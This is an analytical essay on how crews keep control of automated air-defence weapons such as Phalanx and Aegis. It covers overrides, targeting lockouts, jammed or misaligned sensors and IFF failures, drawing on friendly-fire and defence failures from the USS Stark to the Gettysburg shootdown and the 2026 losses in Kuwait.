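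Checking both an aircraft's transponder and its flight path reduces the risk of firing on friendly aircraft. Suppose that 5 per cent of friendly aircraft have a failed transponder and 10 per cent stray from their corridor. If the two problems were unrelated, only one aircraft in 200 would have both. But damage can cause both problems at once, so the second check may add much less protection than this figure suggests. Large numbers of encounters also make rare failures likely. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the US-led coalition had 60 Patriot batteries and its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Batteries could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and a check that failed once in a million observations would have failed several times.

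Barring a weapon from firing in certain directions has a different drawback. A 20-degree sector takes up about 6 per cent of the horizon, so little coverage is lost if attacks come from random directions, but an enemy who works out where the sector is can send every missile through it. Turning the ship helps only if the sector protects part of the ship itself, because a sector that protects a neighbouring ship stays pointed at that ship.

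The tightest limit is to prevent a weapon from firing at all, and this can lead to more deaths than a loose limit. In May 1987 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Stark* was in standby when an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors. The three accidents above killed one person in total. This comparison explains why crews loosen their limits once they expect an attack, but it does not prove that the *Stark* should have had its gun in automatic mode, since the gun might have missed and the crew had no reason to expect an attack.

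### Counter-drone guns

Small drones weaken several of these tests. A propeller-driven attack drone flies at about 50 metres a second, roughly as fast as a light aircraft and slower than many helicopters. A gun with a minimum target speed of 100 metres a second would not engage any of the three, but lowering the minimum enough to engage the drone means speed no longer excludes the others. IFF does not solve this problem, because many friendly drones are too small or cheap to carry a military transponder. The designer has to rely more on cameras, corridors and barred directions.

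Guns on land also have more people around them than guns at sea. A gun firing rounds with the same 5.5-kilometre reach as Phalanx could drop stray bullets anywhere in a circle of about 95 square kilometres. Near most air bases, that area would include homes and roads. Preventing the gun from firing at low angles protects people nearby, but it leaves a gap in the defence against low-flying drones, and bullets fired at high angles still land somewhere. Self-destructing rounds address the danger more directly, provided that the fuses work and the fragments are small.

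Little has been published about the limits built into the counter-drone guns that armed forces fielded in 2025 and 2026. A promise of "no-fire zones" would mean little without details of how they are enforced. A physical stop on the mount still works when every sensor has failed, but a zone drawn on a digital map depends on accurate data on the gun's position and heading.

Political pressure in the United States favours fewer restrictions. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memo dated 5 November 2026 that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo covers approvals for buying and using such weapons, not the settings of individual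 guns. Still, a commander who must report every refusal, but not every risk of approving a request, has a reason to prefer looser limits.

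## Override commands and targeting lockouts

A crew can operate Phalanx, an automatic gun, from a remote control panel in the combat information centre or from a local control panel, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text. Another Navy text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, lists these two panels and the weapon itself as the parts of the system. When an operator decides to stop the gun, the order has to travel from a switch on one of the panels to the weapon and cut off the current that fires the rounds.

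A fault in this path matters more the closer it is to the gun. If damage cuts the cable to one panel, the crew may still be able to use the other, but a fault in the weapon's computer could defeat both. Cutting the power bypasses the computer. The manufacturer's data sheet, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, lists an electric drive for the mount and a pneumatic drive for the gun. The barrels might therefore spin for a moment after a power cut, but each round needs an electric pulse to fire. It is unclear from public descriptions whether the manual override breaks the firing circuit or only sends an instruction to the software, in which case it could fail along with the software.

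Override commands also pass through people, and a spoken order to stop firing can get lost between them, as a warning did in the 1987 attack on the frigate USS *Stark*. The official inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in censored form, records that a lookout called out "missile inbound" over a ship's telephone circuit. The warning reached the bridge and a sailor handling calls in the combat information centre, but not the officer directing the ship's defence.

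### What each order can still stop

| Action | What has to work | What it can still stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "hold fire" order | Someone hears it and acts on it | Shots that need a person's approval | A gun in automatic mode, until someone changes the setting |
| Change from automatic to manual mode | Panel, cable and software | The next engagement, and perhaps the current burst | Anything already in the air |
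| Cut firing circuit | A switch and its wiring | Every later shot, whatever the software orders | Anything already in the air |
| In-flight abort | A radio link or guiding radar, and a missile that depends on it | A missile on its way to the target | Bullets and missiles that guide themselves |

In automatic mode, a spoken order has no effect until someone acts on it at the panel. The keyed Fire Inhibit Switch on Aegis ships, which Montgomery describes as analogue, is a more dependable barrier, but it cannot recall a missile already in flight.

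Even if an override stops the gun instantly, bullets already fired keep flying. Phalanx bullets leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres a second and take at least 1.35 seconds to reach the limit of the gun's effective range. At 75 rounds a second, about 100 bullets are in flight towards a target at that distance when the gun stops firing.

Crews can also block firing long before an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 3*, a Navy course slide, describes the most restrictive state of readiness, in which the crew removes the firing devices and the captain keeps them. No software fault can fire a weapon in that state, but readying the weapons again may take several hours. The Federation's *Weapon Posture 1* describes a state in which the firing devices are in place and the captain may permit automatic engagement, although the crew must still act before any weapon can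 fire.

These precautions depend on the crew knowing the true state of the weapon. In May 1994 sailors on the cruiser USS *Lake Erie*, in port at Pearl Harbor, were testing the firing circuit of a Phalanx when it fired two live rounds. The crew had not noticed the rounds in the ammunition feed, and a Navy investigation found that they had not properly done the required inspections. Nobody was reported hurt.

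### When the operator does nothing

An operator who does nothing may be distracted, absent, or deliberately waiting. The weapon cannot distinguish between these cases, so its default setting determines whether it fires.

If an operator fails to respond in one case in ten, a weapon that needs approval will fail to fire at one in ten real missiles. A weapon that fires unless vetoed will still fire at those missiles, but it will also fire at one in ten of the friendly aircraft that its software has mistaken for missiles.

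If the operator is equally attentive under both defaults, the better default depends on what share of the objects the software selects are real missiles and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a missed missile kills 37 people, as the attack on the *Stark* did, and a mistaken shot kills the two-person crew of a jet. Firing by default then kills fewer people if more than about 5 per cent of the selected objects are real missiles. If the mistaken shot would bring down an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 84 per cent.

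This calculation assumes that the weapon always hits, and it ignores other risks, such as starting a war. But it shows why a crew might reasonably require approval near a busy air route in peacetime and switch to automatic mode when they expect an attack. A more attentive operator reduces the harm under either default but doesn't change the threshold.

Firlej and Taeihagh report that, under US policy, a weapon should end an engagement or request further instructions if it cannot complete the engagement in line with its operator's intentions. This safeguard can work for a fault that the software detects, such as a failed sensor. It doesn't help when the software has classified a friendly aircraft as a missile with high confidence, because the software detects no fault.

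### Lockouts that designers build in

In a targeting lockout, the operator can no longer change the weapon's target. A lost track can cause a lockout, but many weapons also have one by design. The designed lockout begins at the commitment point, the last moment the operator can still change the target.

A crew cannot stop a bullet once it leaves the barrel, but whether they can still stop a missile after launch depends on how it is guided. Some defensive missiles steer towards radar waves that the ship bounces off the target, so the ship has to keep a radar pointed at the target until impact. The crew can stop guiding such a missile at almost any time by switching that radar off, though it then flies on unguided unless it destroys itself. The Standard Missile-2, which Aegis ships carry, needs this radar only in the last phase of flight. Before that, it can receive course updates by radio,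 so in principle the ship can redirect it.

A self-guided missile, such as the Rolling Airframe Missile used for short-range defence on many warships, carries its own seeker and needs nothing from the ship after launch. The commitment point therefore comes earlier, at launch. If such a missile flew for 25 seconds, the longest flight time given above for the Sea Sparrow, the crew might recognise a mistake during that time but could do nothing about it.

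Weapons that search for their own targets extend the lockout much further. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it, so they can lose control of it before it has found a target. Both are offensive weapons, but a defensive interceptor that circled while waiting for drones would raise the same problem if it had no link to its operators.

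Designers accept lockouts partly because guiding a missile occupies the ship's equipment. A ship with two guiding radars, each occupied for 25 seconds per missile, can complete fewer than five engagements a minute. Self-guided missiles remove that limit, which matters when many threats arrive together. Leaving out the radio link also prevents an enemy from jamming it or using it to take over the missile. Changing targets late is also risky, because a missile that turns towards a new target with little speed left may reach neither target.

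The case for a lockout is weaker when the target is slow and alone. A ship facing one propeller-driven drone doesn't need to free its guiding radar for another target, and its crew has minutes in which new information might arrive. A missile that the crew can abort is then the better choice, if the ship carries one.

Automatic re-engagement is a milder form of lockout. If Phalanx's damage check still classifies a hit target as a threat, the gun fires again, as it did in the *Iwo Jima* accident. The operator can intervene but must do so before the next burst.

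Automatic weapons may be designed to keep firing after a hit because a damaged missile can still reach the ship. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second when it is hit 500 metres away can arrive 1.7 seconds later, carried by its own momentum. Ceasing fire too early may lead to the loss of the ship, while firing for too long usually only wastes ammunition. In an exercise, with other ships nearby and a harmless drone as the target, firing for too long is the greater danger. A drone that dropped from 100 metres would take about 4.5 seconds to reach the water, which is long enough for an operator to stop a second burst. But an operator who has just seen the drone hit may assume that the engagement is over.

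### Rounds fired before a stop

The number of rounds a gun fires before a stop takes effect is its rate of fire multiplied by the total delay. That delay includes the time the operator takes to notice a problem, decide to stop the gun and press the control, as well as the time the gun takes to respond. Phalanx can fire at 50 or 75 rounds a second.

| Total delay | Rounds at 50 a second | Rounds at 75 a second |
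|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds, a typical laboratory reaction | 13 | 19 |
| 2 seconds | 100 | 150 |
| 9 seconds, the fastest decision by the *Carney*'s crew | 450 | 675 |
| 21 seconds | 1,050 | 1,550 (the full magazine) |

If a stop takes two seconds, Phalanx fires 150 rounds in that time at its higher rate, almost a tenth of its magazine. It typically fires 100 rounds or more at a target, and a 100-round burst lasts only 1.3 seconds, so the burst ends before the stop takes effect. The override is therefore much better at preventing another burst than at cutting short one already under way.

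The lower firing rate reduces stray rounds by a third for the same delay in stopping the gun. But it also puts fewer rounds in the path of a real missile during the second or two in which the gun can hit it, so it is a poor substitute for stopping the gun faster.

### Scharre's runaway weapon

Scharre argues that the danger of a faulty weapon depends on how much harm it can do before a person regains control, which he calls its damage potential. This grows with the weapon's power, range, speed of attack and ammunition supply, and with the time it takes someone to correct it. A person may be unable to prevent the first mistake but can limit how many follow.

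If a weapon that needs approval attacks the wrong target, the operator can refuse the next request. A supervised weapon may attack several more targets while the operator works out what is happening. An unsupervised one could continue until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre adds that identical weapons share the same software, so a single flaw could make many of them fail at once. Human operators also make mistakes, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same one.

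The argument is weaker for Phalanx than for a long-range missile battery. A runaway Phalanx could kill people on a nearby ship, but it would soon run out of ammunition and would only do harm within a small area. A battery with many missiles and a much longer range could hit several aircraft far apart before anyone understood the fault. Scharre's preference for approval also depends on the operator having enough information to make a real decision, a condition he states in a note.

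Understanding a fault may take longer than stopping the weapon, a point Scharre illustrates with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The plant's operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open, and some of their actions in the meantime made matters worse. A weapon's operator can stop it without diagnosing the fault, but that may be the worst possible response if a missile is on its way.

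In Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), Scharre argues for giving operators physical access to a weapon. After a US Patriot battery shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, its operators could disable it by hand. A software "kill switch", by contrast, works only if the link to the weapon is intact and the weapon still responds to commands. Scharre compares an operator who can disable a weapon by hand to the circuit breakers that regulators imposed on stock markets after automated trading helped cause a crash in 2010.

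A ship's crew can physically reach its weapons, but getting to them takes time. On the *Stark*, a sailor left the combat information centre and armed the launchers for chaff, the radar decoy, in about 45 seconds. A runaway Phalanx would empty its magazine in less than half that time. A crew member who reaches the weapon can prevent a reload or a later engagement, and physical access is more useful for stopping a missile battery that fires one missile at a time than a gun that fires 75 rounds a second.

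### When the defences are not switched on

The attack on the *Stark* shows the opposite danger, a weapon that fails to fire at an approaching missile. According to the U.S. Navy inquiry, the ship's Phalanx stayed in standby throughout. Its operator had left for the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the officer in charge, and nobody took his place.

The USS *Stark*'s radar picked up the Iraqi aircraft at about 20:58. At 21:03 a sailor asked permission to warn the pilot by radio, and the officer directing the defence told him to wait. Two minutes later the aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. It fired its first missile at about 21:07 from 22.5 nautical miles away, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* (1988). At 300 metres a second, a missile would take about two minutes and 20 seconds to reach the ship. During that time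 the crew sent two radio warnings, and an officer trying to take over the weapons console had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair.

Requiring approval did not cause this failure. Manual mode would have produced a recommendation to fire, but with no operator at the panel, it might have gone unanswered. Of the three settings, only automatic mode allowed the gun to fire without an operator.

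Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow. The ship's Phalanx was mounted at the stern and could not point within 30 degrees of the bow, so the missiles approached along the edge of its blind arc. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for training or calibration since 22 March.

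Accounts also differ on the gun's setting. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the gun was off until the crew put it in standby at 21:08. The inquiry's version deserves more weight because investigators questioned the crew under formal procedures, but the gun could not have fired under either version.

The inquiry concluded that the ship's weapons, "if properly employed", could have defended it without taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The captain, Glenn Brindel, disagreed. In a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he admitted failings by the watch but mainly blamed radars and electronics that he said did not work as advertised. Better equipment might have revealed the missiles sooner, but the crew was tracking the aircraft that fired them and still did not prepare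 the gun.

The crew had some reason not to put the gun in automatic mode. Iraqi aircraft flew over US warships every day, and the gun could have fired on one that came close enough. But the crew expected this aircraft to pass no closer than 4 nautical miles, about five times the gun's effective range, so automatic mode would have posed little danger to it if it kept to that course.

The Israeli corvette INS *Hanit* suffered a similar failure on 14 July 2006, when a Hezbollah anti-ship missile hit it off Lebanon and killed four sailors. According to published accounts of the Israeli navy's inquiry, the crew had not activated the ship's automatic missile defences, and the navy had not expected Hezbollah to have such a missile. These accounts are much less detailed than the *Stark* inquiry, so it is unclear from them whether the defences would have worked.

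A crew can prepare for an attack while still requiring human approval to fire. Three days before the attack on the *Stark*, an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*. When it was 39 miles away, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear on the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship, and the crew did not have to decide whether to fire.

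## What jammed or blocked sensors do to the operator's choices

The crew of the *Coontz* could follow the Mirage on radar while deciding what to do. Jamming, fog or faulty equipment can prevent an operator from tracking a target this way. The operator can still stop the gun, because a stop switch needs no information about the target, but may be unable to tell whether stopping it is wise. Retargeting is affected most, because it needs a usable track.

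### How the operator loses a target

A rotating search radar measures an object's position once per turn, and software predicts where the object will be on the next turn. If an echo appears near that point, the software adds it to the track. If none appears, the software "coasts" the track, moving it along the predicted path. The object's symbol keeps moving across the operator's screen even though the radar no longer detects anything there.

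The simplest prediction assumes that the object keeps its course and speed. If the object turns, the error grows with the square of the time since the last reading:

position error = ½ × acceleration × time²

An aircraft turning at 5 g accelerates sideways at about 49 metres per second squared. Its symbol is about 25 metres out of place after 1 second without a reading, and about 220 metres out of place after 3 seconds.

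This problem is worse for radars that turn slowly. If a radar that turns 90 times a minute misses one reading, the gap lasts 1.3 seconds and the error reaches about 44 metres. At 13.5 turns a minute, the gap lasts almost 9 seconds, and a fast aircraft turning this hard can end up more than a kilometre from its symbol.

When an echo returns, the software has to match it to a track. It accepts only echoes inside the gate, a circular area around the track's predicted position. After the 3-second gap, the gate needs a radius of at least 220 metres to include the turning aircraft, but a larger gate also lets in more echoes from birds, waves and other aircraft.

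After several missed readings, the software drops the track, and the operator cannot select the object on the console until it reappears and a new track forms. The new track has a new number, and the identity that the crew had established may be lost. A changed track number added to the confusion aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes* before it shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988.

The software can also swap two tracks. If a friendly jet is chasing a missile and both are inside the gate when their echoes return, the software may switch their labels. If the operator then retargets the weapon to the missile's track, the console accepts the order and shows the weapon aiming at that track, but the weapon is aiming at the jet. A dropped track causes an obvious targeting lockout, but after a swap the operator doesn't know they have lost control of the target.

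Two tracks merge when the radar cannot separate the objects. A radar that sends a simple one-microsecond pulse cannot distinguish two objects less than 150 metres apart in range. Separating objects side by side depends on the width of the beam, and a 1.5-degree beam is about 520 metres across at a distance of 20 kilometres. A jet and a missile within both limits can appear as one symbol, which leaves the operator to choose between sparing the missile and endangering the jet.

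An operator who chooses the right target in good time, from a correctly labelled symbol, may still be unable to retarget the weapon if the symbol's position is wrong. A tracking radar beam 1 degree wide is only 87 metres across at a distance of 5 kilometres. If the position is off by 220 metres, the radar points at empty sky and cannot lock on.

### One picture for operator and weapon

The console usually shows tracks that the weapon's software built from the weapon's own radar, so an error in the radar data affects both what the operator sees and how the firing rules are applied. An operator who checks the software's choice against this display can catch a poor choice but has little chance of catching bad data.

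Suppose the software mistakes 100 aircraft for missiles, 90 because of bad sensor data and 10 because it misclassified good data. An operator who notices 8 of the 10 misclassifications but none of the sensor errors corrects 8 of the 100 mistakes. A perfectly attentive operator at the same console would correct only 10. If a separate source of information exposed half the sensor errors, the first operator would correct 53 without being any more attentive.

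Bode and Watts want operators to understand the software and the situation around them, and to be able to scrutinise the software's choice instead of trusting it too much. Training can help, but it cannot supply facts that the sensors have missed. An operator with no source of information besides the display can only check it for contradictions, such as a supposed missile flying at the speed of a landing jet.

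### Blocking, clutter and decoys

Hills can hide a target, as the curve of the Earth does. A ridge 5 kilometres away that stands 100 metres above the radar hides everything below about 400 metres at 20 kilometres from the radar. A drone that flies behind a hill at 50 metres a second and reappears after 10 seconds could be anywhere within 500 metres of the point where it vanished.

Smoke and fog block cameras but have little effect on most radars. Heavy rain weakens radar echoes, especially at the short wavelengths that many tracking radars use, and produces echoes of its own. Ridges and a ship's masts and funnels can also create blind sectors. Crews can map these sectors in advance, but drifting smoke and rain are harder to plan for.

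Clutter is the unwanted echo from waves, land, rain or birds. Radars remove much of it by filtering out objects whose distance is hardly changing, but the filter can also remove a real target. A jet flying at 175 metres a second, at 85 degrees to the line between it and the radar, closes at only 15 metres a second. If the jet turns onto such a course, the filter may hide it just as it leaves the straight path the software predicts, so its symbol on the display keeps moving in the wrong direction.

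Decoys leave the operator with tracks to select, but most of them are false. If the console shows one missile and four convincing decoys, and the operator needs 5 seconds to review each track, reviewing all five takes 25 seconds, while a supersonic missile arrives from the horizon in only about 28. An operator who skips the review and picks a track at random will be wrong four times out of five, so switching targets could easily make matters worse.

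### Jamming

A noise jammer transmits on the radar's frequencies so that the echo disappears in the noise. If the jammer is on the target itself, the two signals weaken with distance at different rates. The radar's pulse spreads out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of range. The jammer's signal makes only the return trip, so it falls with the square. This gives

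echo strength ÷ jamming strength = constant ÷ (jammer power × range²)

As the target approaches, its echo grows faster than the jamming. The distance at which the radar can pick out the echo is called the burn-through range. If the jammer's power quadruples, this range must halve to keep the ratio of echo to jamming the same.

Suppose the burn-through range is 20 kilometres. The table again uses 1.5 kilometres as the last useful firing point and leaves out processing time.

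| Jammer power | Burn-through range | Veto window at 300 m/s | Veto window at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 km | 62 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 4 times | 10 km | 28 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 16 times | 5 km | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |

Each halving of the burn-through range cuts the window by more than half, because the firing point does not move. The crew of the *Carney* took between nine and 20 seconds to decide. Against the faster missile, it would just have had time for a 20-second decision at the original jamming power, and barely time for a nine-second one at four times that power.

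The rule changes if the jammer is on a separate aircraft that stays at a fixed distance. The jamming then remains constant while the target approaches, and quadrupling the jammer's power shortens the burn-through range by about 30 per cent instead of 50.

Before burn-through, the operator can tell which direction the jamming comes from, but not how far away its source is. The direction may appear on the display as a bright line. Without a distance, the software cannot measure closing speed or check a range limit. If the firing rules require those measurements, the weapon will not fire, and the operator has no usable track to retarget it to.

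Two radars some distance apart can locate a jammer together. Each measures the direction the jamming comes from, and the jammer is where the two lines cross. This works well for one jammer, but with three, the lines can cross at nine points, six of which have no jammer.

A deceptive jammer sends back imitation echoes instead of noise, which can create false tracks or draw a tracking radar away from the real target. If the deception succeeds, the display looks normal, so the operator doesn't get the warning that noise jamming would give.

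### When IFF stops working

If a ship's IFF equipment fails, a contact's failure to reply no longer helps the operator tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. Suppose 19 friendly aircraft and one missile approach the ship during a night, and one friendly transponder in 20 is broken. If the ship's equipment works, about one friendly aircraft will fail to reply, as will the missile, so a silent contact has roughly a 50 per cent chance of being the missile. If the equipment has failed, none of the 20 will reply, and the chance is 5 per cent.

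If the ship's equipment fails, all 20 contacts are silent, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being the missile. An operator who doesn't know about the failure overestimates that chance about tenfold. The display may look the same whether or not the equipment has failed.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) matters most when friendly aircraft and missile batteries defend the same area. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study for the US Congress, calls the danger of friendly fire the main constraint on using fighters and defensive missiles together. The study covers question-and-answer systems, identification that needs no cooperation from the aircraft, and coordination with civilian air traffic control.

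### Misalignment and flight 752

A misaligned radar measures distance and speed correctly but shows objects in the wrong direction. The size of the resulting error depends on how far away the object is:

position error = 2 × range × sin(half the alignment error)

An alignment error of 1 degree makes an object 20 kilometres away appear about 350 metres from its true position. With an error of 107 degrees, an airliner 10 kilometres away appears about 16 kilometres from its true position.

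Such an error is hard to notice because every object on the display rotates by the same amount, so their relative positions still look right. If the radar and the missiles are on the same vehicle, the weapon can still hit what it aims at, so a successful test firing would not reveal the fault.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after it took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. According to World of Aviation, Iran had raised its air defence alert level at around 4 am as tensions with the United States grew, and it reported that the air defence battery had recently moved and "was not properly reoriented".

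Binnie (2020) identifies the weapon as a Tor-M1, a short-range air defence vehicle, and gives the alignment error as 107 degrees, so the airliner appeared to be approaching from the wrong direction. DW reports that Iran's civil aviation body blamed a failure to follow the alignment procedure and wrote that this "initiated a hazard chain".

Communications also failed. According to press accounts of Iran's initial report, the operator announced the target to his command centre, received no answer, and fired without the required approval. The approval requirement was evidently only a procedure. A physical lock that someone else had to release would have prevented the launch despite the radar error, but would also have kept the battery from responding to a real attack while communications were down.

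The misalignment does not fully explain the mistake. It would not have changed the object's measured speed or hidden that the object was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off. A crew that expected cruise missiles may have given those signs too little weight. Contact with civilian air traffic control could have given the crew the independent view it lacked.

The reliability of this account is disputed. *Accident to the Boeing 737 registered UR-PSR operated by Air Ukraine International*, a page by the French accident investigation authority BEA, lists Iran as responsible for the investigation, so the country that shot down the aircraft also established the official cause. SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* quotes an anonymous senior Ukrainian official who called the 2020 account "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story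 so often. Binnie's article also notes a small inconsistency in the report, whose map gives the airliner's false bearing as 56 degrees while the text gives 52.

Iran's final report, published in March 2021, again blamed the misaligned radar and the operator's error. Canada objected that the report "makes no attempt to answer critical questions about what truly happened" (Reuters, *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash*, 2021). The misalignment is plausible and would explain the false direction, but the public evidence for it comes mainly from a government with a strong interest in blaming a small crew.

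### USS *Gettysburg*

The US Navy's investigation of the *Gettysburg*, which shot down an F/A-18 returning to its carrier in December 2024, gives a much fuller account of a failing sensor picture. The Navy released the 152-page report in December 2025 with parts blacked out. The cruiser's captain, not an automatic system, decided to fire. The case shows how a person's judgement can suffer when several sources of information fail together.

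The *Gettysburg* coordinated air defence for the carrier's group. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, lists three systems with known problems aboard the cruiser: the Link 16 network that ships and aircraft use to exchange tracks, a network that combines radar measurements from several platforms, and IFF. In the week before the shooting, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day. In the last five hours, the crew reset the system after five failures without reporting them to their superiors.

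Crew members said the faults left old IFF replies on the display and that the system failed to match some replies with radar data, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew was therefore in the same position as the operator in the example above, who gives too much weight to a contact's silence.

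Other sources that might have corrected the picture also failed. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. Shukla adds that the *Gettysburg*'s crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing for that night's operation, without the plan for the defending fighters. Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Knowing which aircraft were still in the air would have given the crew a check that did not depend on any sensor.

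The cruiser detected the two jets at 23:23 GMT and, by Shukla's timeline, fired its first missile a minute later. Air Force Times puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26. The launches were about 40 seconds apart. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second jet manoeuvred, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

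Some of the remaining data contradicted the identification. The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots (about 154 metres a second), about half the speed Tollast gives for Houthi cruise missiles. It had also checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain, but also that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness.

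Someone could have intervened between the two shots. At 23:25 the carrier group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The group's watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. TWZ reports that the *Gettysburg*'s crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

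The group used "command by negation", which lets a subordinate commander act unless a superior objects, just as some automatic weapons fire unless vetoed. The superior had about 40 seconds to object before the second launch, too little time for a staff that was still trying to find out what had happened. The *Gettysburg*'s Standard Missile-2s needed the ship's radar in the last phase of flight, so aborting them in flight may have been possible, but only someone who knew that the targets were friendly had a reason to order it.

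Accounts differ on how much the equipment contributed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but also lists the IFF malfunction among the causes. The most likely explanation is that "mechanical" excludes software. A Navy officer quoted by TWZ said the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system since the accident.

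An unofficial account suggests that the crew may have identified the jet correctly and then lost that information. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of an Aegis cruiser, said that the jet had returned a friendly IFF reply before the *Gettysburg* shut off its transmissions for the helicopter. Navy Matters' *Network Lessons for Future Warfare* (2025) summarises his interview and cautions that he claimed no official knowledge. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* gives a similar version. If this account is true, interrupting the radar could have broken the link between the track and its identity. The Navy's findings confirm the reduced radar coverage, but press accounts of them do not mention the earlier reply.

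### Losses in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E jets crashed in Kuwait during an Iranian missile and drone attack. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. According to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, the Wall Street Journal later reported that a preliminary inquiry pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot, who had fired three missiles.

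Official confirmation is limited. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that Congressional Research Service data list all three US F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire. Kuwait opened its own inquiry, but neither Kuwait nor the United States appears to have published findings on why the identification failed. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal's sources, Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar.

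That account suggests a rushed identification but doesn't establish that a sensor failed. If a pilot fired the missiles, the account also provides little evidence about automatic weapons on the ground.

A US Army report describes the opposite failure in another attack. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. No radar or other defensive measure detected it and no alarm sounded, according to *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press article in The Straits Times. The soldiers had left their shelters after an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier.

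Without a track, no operator could have approved a shot at the drone or directed a weapon towards it. A weapon relying on the same radar would have had no target either, even in automatic mode. The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent deaths, but soldiers told the Associated Press that commanders had ignored warnings about the port's weak defences. Much of the report is blacked out, so the reason the sensors missed the drone is not public.

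### A second kind of sensor

An infrared sensor detects heat, so radio jamming does not affect it. It can show an operator that something is approaching from the direction in which the radar is jammed. But a single infrared sensor does not measure distance, and fog can block it. It also cannot detect a missile beyond the horizon any better than a radar at the same height.

Two sensors on one mount may also share an alignment error. If both take their heading from the same faulty compass, their bearings will match but be wrong. Designers can prevent this by giving each sensor its own heading reference, though the operator then needs a rule for deciding which sensor to use when the bearings differ.

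Cameras add a picture that a person can interpret. Suppose a camera has a field of view 1 degree wide and 1,000 pixels across. At a distance of 5 kilometres, a jet with a 13-metre wingspan flying straight towards the camera covers about 150 pixels, and a missile half a metre across covers about six. An operator could probably tell the two apart in clear air, but a target flying at 300 metres a second would come within 1.5 kilometres in less than 12 seconds.

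This camera also has a narrow view, covering a strip of sky only 87 metres wide at 5 kilometres. If it is aimed using a track that is 220 metres out of place, the operator will see empty sky. A wider view would include the target, but with fewer pixels on it. The camera is therefore useful for checking a track's identity but poor at recovering a lost track.

Recognition software can examine the image faster than a person. It generally makes more mistakes when haze, blur or an obstacle makes the image unlike those used to train it, but the confidence it reports may not fall accordingly. Suppose the software is right 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 70 per cent in haze, but reports 95 per cent confidence in both. An operator who questions only results with less than 90 per cent confidence will question none of them, although 30 per cent of those in haze are wrong. Tests in clear weather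 would not reveal the problem, because the reported confidence is accurate in those conditions.

### Shared tracks and better displays

Another ship or a radar aircraft can detect a missile that is beyond the defending ship's horizon or hidden from it by a ridge. Sharing tracks gives the operator more time to veto an engagement and can provide a view that does not depend on the ship's own radar. Sharing does not help if the other platform's data are wrong. For example, a ship whose compass is off by 1 degree misplaces an aircraft 50 kilometres away by about 870 metres. The receiving ship may then display one aircraft as two, with the friendly label on only one of them.

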